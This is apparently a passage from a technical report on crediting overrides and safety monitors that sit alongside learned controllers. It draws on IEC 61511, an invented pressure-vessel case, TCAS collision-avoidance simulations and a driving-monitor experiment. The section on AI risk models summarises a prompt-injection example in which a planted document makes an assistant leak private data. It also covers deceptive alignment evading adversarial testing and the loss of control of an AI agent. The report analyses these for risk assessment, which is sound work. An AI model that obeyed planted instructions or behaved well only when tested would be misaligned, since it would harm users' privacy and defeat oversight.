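The limit of 10 also affects sequences that start elsewhere. Even if engineers improved the override until it failed in only one in a thousand of them, the plant couldn't claim a risk reduction factor above 10 unless the whole control system met IEC 61511. The first column would therefore stay at 0.01.

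A LOPA analyst might also question the rate of 0.05 a year for the controller's own errors. The usual figure for a control loop failure in the Purdue slides is 0.1 a year. With that figure and no credit on self-caused sequences, the total rises to 1.2 × 10⁻³. However, the figure is for conventional loops, and a learned controller could fail more or less often.

The one claim that clause 9.3.4 allows on self-caused sequences is more useful for something other than the override. Suppose the plant adds a high-pressure alarm with its own gauge, which runs through the same control system, and the operator fails to respond in time on one occasion in ten. For sequences that start elsewhere, the plant can claim both the override and the alarm. For the controller's own errors, it can claim the alarm. The Purdue slides ask for about 20 minutes of response time, which a sudden unneeded override may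 not leave, so that row gets no credit. The total is then

(0.001 + 0.005 + 0.01) × 0.01 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ a year,

less than a quarter of the figure without the alarm.

### An override that shares a model, sensors or training data

Instead of adding an alarm, engineers could try to separate the override from the controller well enough to earn credit. Let s be the share of the controller's errors whose cause also disables the override. If the override fails on the rest as often as it fails on other sequences, its failure probability on self-caused sequences is

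s + (1 − s) × 0.1.

This is the THERP formula again, but the degree of dependence, s, is now a share of errors. In a conventional loop, many failures come from a sensor or a valve, and few from the processor. If the processor caused 2% of failures and the override had its own sensor and valve, s would be 0.02. The override would then fail on 11.8% of self-caused sequences, which gives a credit of 8.5. For the vessel, s is still 0.78.

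The limits in clause 9.3.4 make sense for functions that share a processor, because a processor is seldom the source of the decision that starts an accident. A learned model produces every control decision, so when two functions share a model, they share the component most likely to be wrong.

| What the override shares with the controller | Errors that can defeat both | Reasonable credit on self-caused sequences |
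|---|---|---|
| Model and gauges | Misjudgments and gauge drift | None |
| Model only | Misjudgments | None, except for sequences that gauge drift starts |
| Gauges only | Gauge drift | None for drift; for the rest, whatever tests support |
| Training data only | Situations missing from the data | Whatever tests support |
| Processor only | Processor faults | Up to 10 |

The last column is a judgment, because the standard has no rule for trained models. A note to clause 9.3.5 lists factors to consider when assessing separation, including processors, field devices, program databases and engineering tools. The list omits training data, but its items are only examples, and shared data can cause the same mistake in two models just as a shared program can.

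A second copy of the model is no better than a hot backup, and may be worse. A monitoring circuit can detect that a processor has stopped, but a model that produces a wrong assessment of the vessel is still running normally, so nothing triggers the switch to the copy.

Running the two functions as separate software on one machine raises the further problem of proving that they are independent. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, describes controllers that run both control and safety code with logical separation between them. Tools exist to keep the two apart, but the association finds that demonstrating their independence is harder. It also notes that one organisation often builds both parts and so must take particular care to treat them separately. For a learned override, this could mean using a different team, with its own data and its own criteria for recognising overpressure.

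#### Evidence for a claim

Bridges and Casarez's rule for human barriers would also suit a learned override. To claim a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response, a site must keep records of drills in which operators acted correctly and fast enough at least 90% of the time, or at least 99% of the time to claim 0.01. The vessel's override would pass drills that began with a failed pump but fail drills that began with the controller's errors.

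The main difficulty is making the tests represent the errors the controller will make in service, including those nobody has seen yet. The number of tests is a smaller obstacle. If an override stops 29 self-caused sequences in a row, engineers can be 95% confident that the override fails on no more than one in ten. Five in a row would support a credit of 2.

Everyday operation doesn't provide this evidence. Foord and colleagues give the formula for hardware that has to work on demand:

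probability of failure on demand = T / (2 × MTTF),

where T is the time between tests and MTTF the mean time to failure. Their example is a function that fails once in 50 years on average and protects against two hazards, one that arises every two weeks and one that arises every ten years. The common hazard tests the function every 0.04 years, so its probability of failing on the rare one is only 0.04 / 100 = 4 × 10⁻⁴. The same equipment qualifies for level 1 against the common hazard and level 3 against the rare one.

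This works because a stuck valve stays stuck regardless of the hazard. Routine control would also reveal a stuck valve on the vessel, but it wouldn't reveal that the model makes wrong decisions when an outlet is blocked, because outlets are seldom blocked during routine control. The formula therefore applies to the override's hardware but not to its decisions. Any credit that tests support may also lapse when engineers retrain the model.

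### The case for refusing credit, and the case against

A plant could avoid all this by giving a learned override no credit whenever its controller started the sequence. The analyst wouldn't have to measure dependence, which is difficult, and retraining couldn't invalidate the figure because it would already be the worst case. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the third part of the standard, warns that its methods can underestimate risk if analysts don't properly consider common causes and the independence of barriers. For the vessel, giving no credit overstates the accident frequency by only a sixth, while an unjustified credit of 10 would understate it by more than half.

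*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five industries and finds that all of them combine probabilities with fixed requirements. An aircraft must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, doesn't accept probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them. An analyst who assumes that the override always fails on the controller's own errors is adding a similar fixed requirement to a probabilistic calculation.

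Giving the override no credit on any sequence is much harder to defend. The vessel's override prevents 0.09 overpressures a year that start elsewhere, but the analyst would ignore this benefit and still have to count the harm from unneeded overrides. The calculated accident frequency would then be 1.6 × 10⁻³, slightly higher than the 1.5 × 10⁻³ without an override. A plant that chose its design by these figures would remove the override, and its real accident frequency would rise from 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

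Even the narrower refusal can favour the worse of two designs. A second controller, for example, might start slightly more sequences, 0.06 a year instead of 0.05, but have an override that stops 60% of them instead of 20%.

| | Present controller | Second controller |
|---|---|---|
| Self-caused sequences a year | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Share that the override stops | 20% | 60% |
| Accidents a year, no credit on self-caused sequences | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
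| Accidents a year, actual | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The refusal makes the second controller look worse, although it causes about a quarter fewer accidents. It also gives developers no reason to improve how well a controller recovers from its own mistakes.

The narrower refusal still seems the right default because evidence for self-correction is often missing. A plant that has tested its override on the controller's own errors should get the credit those tests support. Engineers comparing designs can calculate the frequency with and without that credit. If the ranking of the designs changes, the decision depends on the override's ability to correct its controller, and more tests are worth running.

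IEC 61511 allows this. An annex to Part 3 covers plants with several safety systems and describes fault tree and state-transition methods alongside simpler corrections. Marszal likewise recommends a fault tree whenever two credited functions share a control system.

### How risk models for AI draw the component

Recent risk models for AI deal mainly with general-purpose systems, whose harms are larger than those of a burst pressure vessel and whose failure records are much thinner. The models still use fault and event trees, so modelers must again decide where to put the AI in them.

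#### AI as the source of harm

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. It traces pathways from a property of an AI system, such as a capability, an area of knowledge or internet access, through intermediate steps to harm in society. In one example, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in the knowledge store of an assistant that can take in outside documents. The assistant later retrieves the document while answering a routine query and forwards private data to someone who shouldn't have it.

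Wisakanto and colleagues divide hazards into two kinds. Incompetence-based hazards arise when a system fails at something people want it to do, and competence-based hazards arise when it succeeds at something they don't want. An unneeded override caused by a misreading is an incompetence-based hazard. If the vessel's controller ran the vessel close to its limit because training had rewarded production too heavily, the hazard would be competence-based. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms and consider them harder to predict.

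These pathways start with the AI, and safeguards appear in them as obstacles that it or an attacker gets past. One listed example of an intermediate step is unusual account activity that bypasses automated security alerts. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that safety measures may work in testing but fail in deployment, or that the system may circumvent them. Circumvention is a stronger form of dependence than the vessel has, because a more capable system could find a barrier's weak points and exploit them, whereas the vessel's controller defeats its override by being wrong twice.

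They suggest representing dependence between events with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each event has a table of probabilities for every combination of the events that influence it. They also ask assessors to consider pairs of system properties together and to account for correlation, such as when many healthcare providers adopt similar models and so make similar mistakes.

Because data are scarce, they estimate likelihood in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. This is sensible for events without precedent, but it can conceal double counting. A band from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ would contain both the naive and the correct accident frequency for the vessel, so the assessor wouldn't notice the fourfold error.

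Touzet and colleagues quote the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

Each probability is conditional on what came before, so the product doesn't assume independence. But the barriers' effect is included in the last two terms and has no separate factor, so the formula can't show how much credit a particular barrier has received.

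#### AI as a safeguard, and as both

Touzet and colleagues review the methods available for modelling AI risk and give an example for each. The table shows where the AI and the barriers appear in five of them.

| Method | What goes wrong | Barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | AI-generated disinformation destabilises an election | Human oversight |
| Event tree | A developer releases a model that can write convincing phishing messages | Existing cyber defences |
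| Bow-tie, which joins a fault tree and an event tree at one central event | People lose control of a powerful AI agent | Adversarial testing, limits on computing power, shutdown protocols and others |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | Training teaches an AI to deceive its reviewers | The training process that should have aligned it |
| System-theoretic process analysis, which looks for unsafe control actions | A user gets instructions for making a pathogen | An automated policy engine and a human override |

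None of these examples has one AI component that both starts a sequence and then acts as a barrier against it. The failure modes example comes closest, because the mechanism that should make the AI safe is part of the AI itself. But that mechanism fails before the AI does any harm and cannot stop it later. In the last example, the user's attempt is the initiating event, and the automated policy engine is a barrier that wrongly approves a disguised request.

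Published risk models do treat AI as a safeguard elsewhere, such as when a model detects phishing messages. An analyst who counts each attack as an independent trial will underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from failed attempts. The vessel's rechecks have the opposite problem, since the situation may not change between them.

Both roles appear together in a single remark, that progress in AI makes cyber attacks more sophisticated while also improving defences. The suggested method is a copula, a function that joins the separate probability distributions of two quantities and describes how they vary together. However, the example concerns AI capabilities in general. The attacker and defender may use different models, so the example doesn't represent a component that has to correct its own mistake.

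Touzet and colleagues argue that published estimates tend to neglect dependence, and they recommend modelling it with Bayesian networks and copulas. Dependence matters in their bow-tie, where one cause is deceptive alignment, in which an AI appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't, and one barrier is adversarial testing. A deceptive system might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Under Bridges and Casarez's test of independence, adversarial testing should then get no credit on the path that begins with deception, although it could still get credit on other paths.

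#### Drawing both roles in one network

The tools in these papers can represent a component with both roles, although the papers' examples don't. For the vessel, an analyst could draw a Bayesian network that begins with the cause of the sequence. An arrow runs from the cause to the override because the override's chance of failing depends on the cause. The controller's own errors are divided into lasting misreadings, which always defeat the override, and temporary slips, after which the override is as likely to fail as it is after any outside cause.

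| Cause | Sequences a year | Chance that the override fails | Reach the relief valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the controller | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Lasting misreading | 0.039 | 1 | 0.039 |
| Passing slip | 0.011 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

These add up to 0.05 a year, and unneeded overrides bring the total to 0.06, as before. The network also predicts that if a second gauge halved the number of lasting misreadings, the total would fall to about 0.04 a year, or 4 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year. The gauge would prevent some sequences and reduce the most common cause of a disabled override.

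A copula could match the same record of how often the two failures occur together, but Touzet and colleagues note that it describes dependence without assuming a cause. An analyst using one could not calculate the benefit of the second gauge.

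## Simulation studies of aircraft collision avoidance

The vessel's figures are invented, but aviation has estimates based on real traffic for a barrier that sometimes causes the accident it is meant to prevent. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a type of equipment that international standards call ACAS. It tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. Since the 1980s, analysts have estimated both the collisions it would cause and those it would prevent.

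Like the vessel's override, TCAS acts on its own estimate of danger and often issues instructions when there is none. But engineers wrote its rules by hand rather than training it, and a pilot has to carry out its instructions.

### How an order to climb or descend can cause a collision

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with their altitude. It divides the distance to each aircraft by the closing speed to get the time left before the two meet. TCAS issues a resolution advisory when this time falls below a threshold and the aircraft also look likely to pass too close in altitude. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) gives a typical threshold of 25 to 30 seconds. The advisory may be an order to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute or more, or only to limit a climb or descent. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate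 so that their advisories are compatible. TCAS can later strengthen or reverse an advisory.

Kuchar's *Safety Analysis Methodology for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Collision Avoidance Systems* describes a case in which a late pilot response to TCAS brings two aircraft closer together than they would have been without it. One aircraft is climbing and intends to level off at about 4,600 feet, while another, flying level at 4,800 feet, is about to descend. Without TCAS, they would pass about 700 feet apart. TCAS issues a descend order to the first and a climb order to the second. If both pilots respond after the standard five seconds, the aircraft pass 780 feet apart. If the first pilot takes ten seconds, both units start switching between climb and descend orders, and the aircraft pass 50 feet apart. Kuchar chose the case to show the problem and considers it unlikely in practice.

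A third aircraft can also make an otherwise safe TCAS order dangerous. *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith, 2009) simulated 253,720 encounters in which TCAS had to deal with two other aircraft at once. TCAS caused 1,055 near-collisions, compared with 203 when only one of the two was simulated. In some of these encounters, TCAS directed its own aircraft away from one aircraft and into the path of the other.

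### Resolved, unresolved and induced collisions

To separate the harm from the benefit, analysts simulate each encounter twice from the same starting conditions, once with TCAS and once without. They usually count near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, as a substitute for actual collisions. A resolved collision happens only in the run without TCAS, an unresolved collision happens in both runs, and an induced collision happens only in the run with TCAS. The risk ratio is

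risk ratio = (unresolved + induced) / (resolved + unresolved),

where the denominator is the number of collisions without the system.

*ACAS safety studies* (Carpenter, 2004), a review for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, quotes a 1993 estimate by an expert panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. The table compares this estimate with the vessel's overpressures in a century.

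| | Aircraft with TCAS | Vessel with its override |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents without the barrier | 100 | 15 |
| Resolved | 93 | 10 |
| Unresolved | 7 | 5 |
| Induced | 4 | 1 |
| Accidents with the barrier | 11 | 6 |
| Risk ratio | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Coverage is the share of would-be accidents that a barrier prevents, given the mix of demands it meets. It is 93% for TCAS and 67% for the vessel's override. TCAS causes more than a third of the collisions that remain, but there would be nine times as many collisions without it. Carpenter warns against treating the panel's figures as precise. They were a compromise between estimates for different airspaces and were based on the assumption that pilots responded correctly.

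He also explains why an analyst can't find the rate of induced collisions by multiplying the 4% by a guessed collision rate. Like the harm from the vessel's unneeded overrides, induced collisions arise when there was no demand, so their number probably doesn't depend on the original collision rate. A later European study assumed 30 collisions per billion flight hours without TCAS and found that induced collisions came to 4.5% of that, or 1.35 per billion hours. If better air traffic control cut the original rate tenfold but left the same awkward encounters, TCAS would still induce 1.35 collisions per billion hours, or 45% of the new original rate of 3. Carpenter remarks that an absolutely safe airspace might be better off without ACAS, although nobody had yet found a real airspace where ACAS was not expected to help.

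### From radar tracks to a fault tree

Flight tests can't produce enough close encounters to measure a risk ratio, so researchers pick out close encounters from radar recordings and use them to build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move in the last minute or so before they meet. A computer can then generate as many new encounters from the model as a study needs. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) used a model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from nine months of US radar data, which covered more than 24 million flight hours and contained 393,077 encounters.

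Many of the recorded aircraft were already obeying TCAS, so their tracks still contain the avoiding manoeuvre when researchers replay them "without TCAS", and TCAS appears to add little. The plant records discussed earlier have a similar flaw, but there it exaggerated the benefit. Kuchar corrects for this by running the recorded tracks through the TCAS program, finding where it would have issued an advisory, and continuing each aircraft on its earlier course from that point.

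The simulation then adds sensor errors, a pilot's delay and the aircraft's response. Kuchar's version runs certified TCAS code from a manufacturer. The overall probability of a near-collision weights each kind of situation by how often it occurs:

P(near-collision) = Σ P(situation) × P(near-collision, given the situation).

A fault tree supplies the conditions that each simulation assumes, such as whether the other aircraft has a working transponder and whether the pilot responds. The tree has the same structure as the two-role formula for harm. One branch combines "on course for a near-collision" with "the systems do not resolve it", and the other combines "not on course for a near-collision" with "the systems induce one". An analyst can change the assumed share of pilots who respond without rerunning the simulations.

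The European version of this tree has 51 diagrams and 61 event probabilities. Carpenter notes that it also uses exclusive OR, which is true only when exactly one input is true, and that it isn't a fault tree in the strict specialist sense. The team knew of no fault tree software that would combine the probabilities correctly, so they used a spreadsheet.

Adding these conditions makes TCAS look much less effective. Arino, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe*, report the following results:

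| Case | Risk ratio | Induced part |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots respond as intended | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| One aircraft has TCAS and its pilot responds as intended | 22.9% | 13.7% |
| European airspace, with 62.9% of aircraft equipped and realistic pilots | 29.9% | 4.5% |

The induced part is fairly small in the last row partly because some pilots ignore their advisories and some aircraft never receive any. Both problems raise the total risk, but an advisory can't cause a collision if nobody follows it. A low rate of induced accidents may therefore mean only that a barrier seldom acts.

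Pilots who respond badly are a greater danger. Arino and colleagues examined 56 recorded advisories that required a change in the flight path. Pilots reacted to only 31, and none of their reactions was close to the standard one. In simulations where every pilot responded as intended, the risk ratio was 9.0%, including 3.7% induced. When every pilot responded late and too gently, it rose to 63.3%, including 33.7% induced. Tests of the vessel's override could miss similar harm if they assumed that the vent opens instantly.

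### Überlingen and version 7.1

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Boeing's crew had received a TCAS instruction to descend, and the Tupolev's crew had received one to climb. An air traffic controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

If one aircraft moves the wrong way, TCAS should detect this and reverse its instructions. Espindle and colleagues report that it failed to do so at Überlingen and in a 2001 near-collision over Japan that injured people. European analysts had discovered the weakness through modelling in early 2000, before either event.

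Carpenter describes an earlier version of TCAS with which two aircraft came close together about once a month when one pilot followed TCAS and the other followed air traffic control. The controller and TCAS can defeat each other because both direct the same aircraft. An analyst checking for common components would miss this and find them independent, since they share no hardware. The vessel could have the same problem if an operator and the override responded to an overpressure with opposite actions.

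Carpenter points out that after a real collision it is very difficult to tell whether ACAS caused it or failed to prevent it. Researchers can run a simulated encounter again without the system, which they cannot do with a real one.

Version 7.1 changed the rules for reversing an advisory when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. It also replaced the spoken order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by moving the wrong way. Espindle and colleagues compared it with version 7.0 on 500,000 simulated encounters:

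| Situation | Risk ratio, version 7.0 | Risk ratio, version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots comply | 1.61% | 1.59% |
| One pilot ignores the advisory | 9.85% | 9.61% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% |

Pilot compliance affects the risk far more than the software version does. With version 7.1, if one pilot ignores the advisory, the risk ratio is six times as high and its induced part rises about 14-fold, from 0.31% to 4.27%. Under the same noncompliance, upgrading to version 7.1 reduces induced near-collisions from 4.49% of the original risk to 4.27% and hardly changes the unresolved part.

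Average results can hide encounters that a change makes worse. Chludzinski looked for these among about 8.4 million simulated encounters designed to stress TCAS. When one pilot ignored the advisory, version 7.1 prevented 648 near-collisions that had occurred with version 7.0, but 40 new ones occurred. When both pilots complied, version 7.1 prevented no additional near-collisions, and 23 new ones occurred, 21 of them induced.

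In most of the 23 cases, TCAS directed an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet a minute to reverse direction. While that aircraft was slowing its climb or descent, both aircraft appeared to be moving the same way, so the new rules triggered an unnecessary reversal. Chludzinski did not consider this alarming, because such rapid climbs and descents seldom occur with the altitude equipment involved in nearly all of the cases. The test deliberately used difficult encounters, so its counts help identify where the new rules fail but can't be used to estimate how often they would fail in service.

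The risk ratio also depends heavily on where the aircraft fly. The new reversal rules gave a risk ratio of 20.2% in encounters modelled on European traffic when one pilot ignored the advisory, about twice the US figure. Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the larger share of European aircraft that were climbing or descending, because TCAS predicts the altitude of such aircraft less accurately.

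Their own figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Against aircraft without TCAS, version 7.0 had a US risk ratio of 10.8% if the other aircraft was flying level and 16.1% if it was climbing or descending. Even if every such aircraft in Europe had been climbing or descending, the US results would imply a ratio of about 16%, but the European figure was 23.1%. The models also differ in their construction and in how often aircraft meet. An analyst can't transfer a credit measured in one environment to another by adjusting for a single known difference.

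### Limits on harm, and credit for the barrier

In 1989, ICAO's panel set separate limits on unresolved and induced collisions, expressed as shares of the existing risk and, for the long term, as absolute rates. In 1993 it effectively put these limits aside, reasoning that the results depended on how each country designed and managed its airspace, so the limits constrained air traffic management rather than the design of ACAS. Carpenter adds that the limits "were not and are not met".

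It was convenient to drop limits that the system did not meet, but the argument has some force. The same software can be twice as risky in one airspace as in another, so no manufacturer could guarantee a rate everywhere. In 1997, ICAO instead fixed the test conditions, including the encounter model and the pilot's response, and set maximum risk ratios for the software:

| Other aircraft | Maximum risk ratio |
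|---|---|
| Has no ACAS | 0.18 |
| Has ACAS, but its pilot does not respond | 0.32 |
| Has ACAS, and its pilot responds | 0.04 |

These maximums apply to unresolved and induced collisions together, so a new design could meet them while causing more collisions, as long as it prevented enough others. This is the break-even rule with a demanding margin and equal severity for both kinds of accident. If a plant's operators consider accidents caused by the override less acceptable than those it fails to stop, they have to set a separate limit on the accidents it causes.

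ICAO also excludes ACAS when calculating whether air traffic control is safe enough. Controllers must separate aircraft as if none of them carried it, although large airliners have to. Under this rule, Carpenter would assess a change in procedures by first showing that it is safe without ACAS and then checking that ACAS would still reduce the risk under the new procedures. If it would not, he recommends turning ACAS off in that airspace rather than giving up a beneficial change.

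The same arrangement could work for the vessel. Earlier, giving the override no credit made it look useless. A plant could avoid this by requiring the vessel to meet its accident limit without the override, then fitting the override only if its risk ratio was below 1. The drawback is that the plant needs enough other protection to meet the limit.

### Choosing advisories by their expected cost

TCAS rules have become hard to change because fixing one type of encounter can cause problems in another. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes the approach behind ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Engineers model how aircraft move and assign penalties to alerts and collisions, and a computer works out the advisories.

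The early prototype uses the difference in altitude, the time to closest approach, each aircraft's vertical speed and any advisory already in force. For every combination, it calculates the expected future penalty for ordering a climb, ordering a descent or doing nothing, and selects the action with the lowest penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.1 for an alert. An immediate alert is then better than never alerting only if it lowers the probability of a collision by more than 0.1.

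The calculation also accounts for the option of alerting later. In one example, a collision is certain if the system never alerts. An immediate alert might not prevent it, but an alert one step later certainly would. A rule that alerts whenever the probability of a collision without an alert passes a threshold would alert immediately, but the prototype waits.

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared the prototype with TCAS version 7.1 on 500,000 encounters with aircraft that had no collision avoidance system. Scaled to a million encounters, the results were:

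| Outcome | TCAS 7.1 | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions prevented | 2,930 | 2,880 |
| Near-collisions not prevented | 61 | 108 |
| Near-collisions induced | 36 | 85 |
| Unneeded advisories that did no harm | 508,000 | 128,000 |

Without altimeter errors, these counts give risk ratios of 3.2% for TCAS and 6.4% for the prototype. Including those errors raises the ratios to 5.5% and 13.6%. The prototype was at a disadvantage because it could not change an advisory after issuing it, and its model covered only vertical movement. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected later versions to do much better.

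The table also gives the probability that an unneeded override does harm, which is very hard to measure for the vessel. It is about 1 in 14,000 for TCAS and about 1 in 1,500 for the prototype. The prototype issued only a quarter as many unneeded advisories but induced more than twice as many near-collisions, because each unneeded advisory was about nine times as likely to do harm. An engineer who compared only the number of false alarms would therefore choose the system that induced more near-collisions.

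Tables of precomputed advisories can take up a lot of memory, so researchers have since trained neural networks to reproduce them in a more compact form. Such a network is a learned component with a narrow task. Its small errors matter most where the best advisory changes from climb to descend, because a slight difference in output could reverse the advisory. The table's risk ratio therefore doesn't automatically apply to the network, which needs to be tested separately in the encounter model.

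### Withholding advisories near the ground

The safest design sometimes prevents the barrier from acting. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that TCAS issues no resolution advisories at its lowest sensitivity setting, and that the setting usually depends on altitude. Near the ground, an order to descend could itself cause a crash. According to Carpenter, the possibility of an advisory leading a pilot to fly into the ground caused particularly heated debate during the design of ACAS.

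On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the accident partly to how the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army designed the airspace, oversaw safety and managed risk. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists limitations in both aircraft's collision avoidance systems among the contributing factors. The jet was so close to the airport that it was probably too low for its TCAS to issue a resolution advisory, but that alone doesn't establish that an advisory would have prevented the collision.

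Equipping helicopters with a collision avoidance system is a possible alternative to allowing TCAS to act at lower altitudes. NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a set of slides from its board meeting, reports a simulation in which the helicopter carried ACAS Xr, a system for rotorcraft that is still under development. The risk of a near-collision fell by more than half, with no change to the altitudes at which the jet's TCAS withholds advisories.

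In an event tree, demands that arise while the barrier is switched off need their own path, on which the barrier gets no credit. If a share a of would-be collisions happens there and the barrier has a risk ratio r elsewhere, the overall risk ratio is

a + (1 − a) × r.

If 5% of would-be collisions happened at altitudes where TCAS withholds its advisories, and its risk ratio elsewhere were 1.6%, the overall risk ratio would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.016, or 6.5%. Most of the remaining risk would come from the altitudes without advisories. The same would apply to the vessel if its engineers disabled the override during start-up, when venting might be dangerous.

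### Applying the method to a learned override

TCAS is unusually suitable for this kind of study. It can give only a few different orders, and an encounter lasts about a minute and usually involves two aircraft. Radar records show the situations TCAS will meet, and the run without TCAS is well defined because both aircraft continue as planned. Researchers could test a learned override with an equally narrow task in the same way, and they already use paired runs to test learned controllers in driving simulators.

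For the vessel, engineers could simulate pump failures, blocked outlets and ordinary operation, and run each case with the override enabled and disabled. The runs of ordinary operation are essential because only they can reveal accidents caused by unneeded overrides. Engineers would also need to include sensor faults and the delay before the vent opens.

Sequences that the vessel's controller starts itself are harder to include in the encounter model. TCAS does not fly the aircraft, so the situations it faces come from pilots and air traffic controllers, except for knock-on encounters that its own advisories create. The vessel's controller, however, starts a third of the sequences that its override has to stop. Retraining the controller changes those sequences, so the engineers would have to rebuild that part of the model each time.

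The comparison without the barrier also has to match the question. Disabling only the override shows the value of the override, but not whether the plant should have a learned controller at all. To answer that, the engineers would have to specify what would run the vessel instead, such as a conventional controller or a human operator, and simulate the replacement's mistakes too.

A general-purpose AI agent has no equivalent of the radar archive. Its tasks vary widely, and people may give it new ones because they trust its safeguards. Researchers could calculate a risk ratio for an invented set of situations, but a different set could change the result severalfold. Even for aircraft, which have millions of recorded flight hours, switching from the US model to the European one roughly doubled some of the ratios.

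## Experiments with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor

Retraining the vessel's controller changes the sequences that its override has to stop. The same is true of a separate monitor, even if nobody changes the monitor, because the controller determines which emergencies reach it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured this effect with a simulated car.

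The experiments tested a common shortcut in safety arguments. An engineer estimates how often the controller gets into danger and, separately, the monitor's coverage. The engineer then multiplies the danger rate by one minus the coverage to estimate the accident rate, just as an event tree multiplies probabilities along a path. This takes far less testing than observing the accident rate directly. If coverage also stayed the same after the controller was retrained, only the controller would need new tests.

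### One brake and five stages of training

A single neural network drove the car, turning sensor data directly into driving commands. It was trained through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of training. The monitor was ordinary software that used lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses. It tracked obstacles, estimated their relative speed and braked if the car came too close. The controller relied on other sensors.

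Trips started from 150 places in a simulated town. Each trip ran at four levels of traffic, with four random variations per level, for a total of 2,400 scenarios. The easiest level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the hardest had twice as many of both.

Each version of the controller first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the recorded trip with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Earlier alerts counted as false alarms and had no effect on the car. Without this restriction, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so much that it never met the hazard, and the researchers could not have told whether the monitor would have handled that hazard.

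These are the results at the easiest level:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the controller's own crash rate fell by 42%, but coverage fell by a quarter, and the whole car's crash rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km, averaged over the four traffic levels. An engineer who still used the stage 2 coverage would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, which is 39% too low.

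Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error, so the small rise at the easiest level could be due to chance. However, the car did worse with the stage 5 controller than with the stage 2 controller at all four levels, by as much as 18% when the number of vehicles doubled.

Coverage, the share of crashes the monitor caught, didn't fall steadily. From stage 1 to stage 2, the controller's crash rate almost halved while coverage stayed at 0.76, so an engineer who checked only those two stages might have concluded that coverage was stable. At stage 3, coverage fell even though the controller crashed more often than at stage 2.

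### How better driving lowered coverage

Splitting the average crash rates into those the brake prevented and those it did not shows where the improvement came from:

| Crashes per km, averaged over traffic levels | Stage 2 | Stage 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented by the brake | 0.449 | 0.244 | −46% |
| Not prevented by the brake | 0.154 | 0.174 | +13% |
| Total without the brake | 0.603 | 0.418 | −31% |

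On balance, training removed only crashes that the brake would have prevented anyway. This could happen if, for example, the controller learned to slow down for a stationary car ahead, which lidar detects easily, but not for a pedestrian who steps out too late for the brake to help. In terms of difficulty functions, training improved the controller mainly in situations that were already easy for the brake.

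The crashes that the brake couldn't prevent also became more frequent. Removing easy-to-stop errors alone would not have changed the rate of these crashes, so the stage 5 controller must have made some hard-to-stop errors more often than the stage 2 controller.

The same thing could happen to the vessel. Its controller starts 0.05 sequences a year, of which the override stops 0.01 and misses 0.04. Suppose retraining removes the 0.01 that the override would have stopped. The controller then starts 20% fewer sequences, but 0.04 a year still reach the relief valve. The override's failure probability on sequences the controller starts has risen from 0.8 to 1. An analyst who kept the old probability would predict that only 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032 a year reach the valve.

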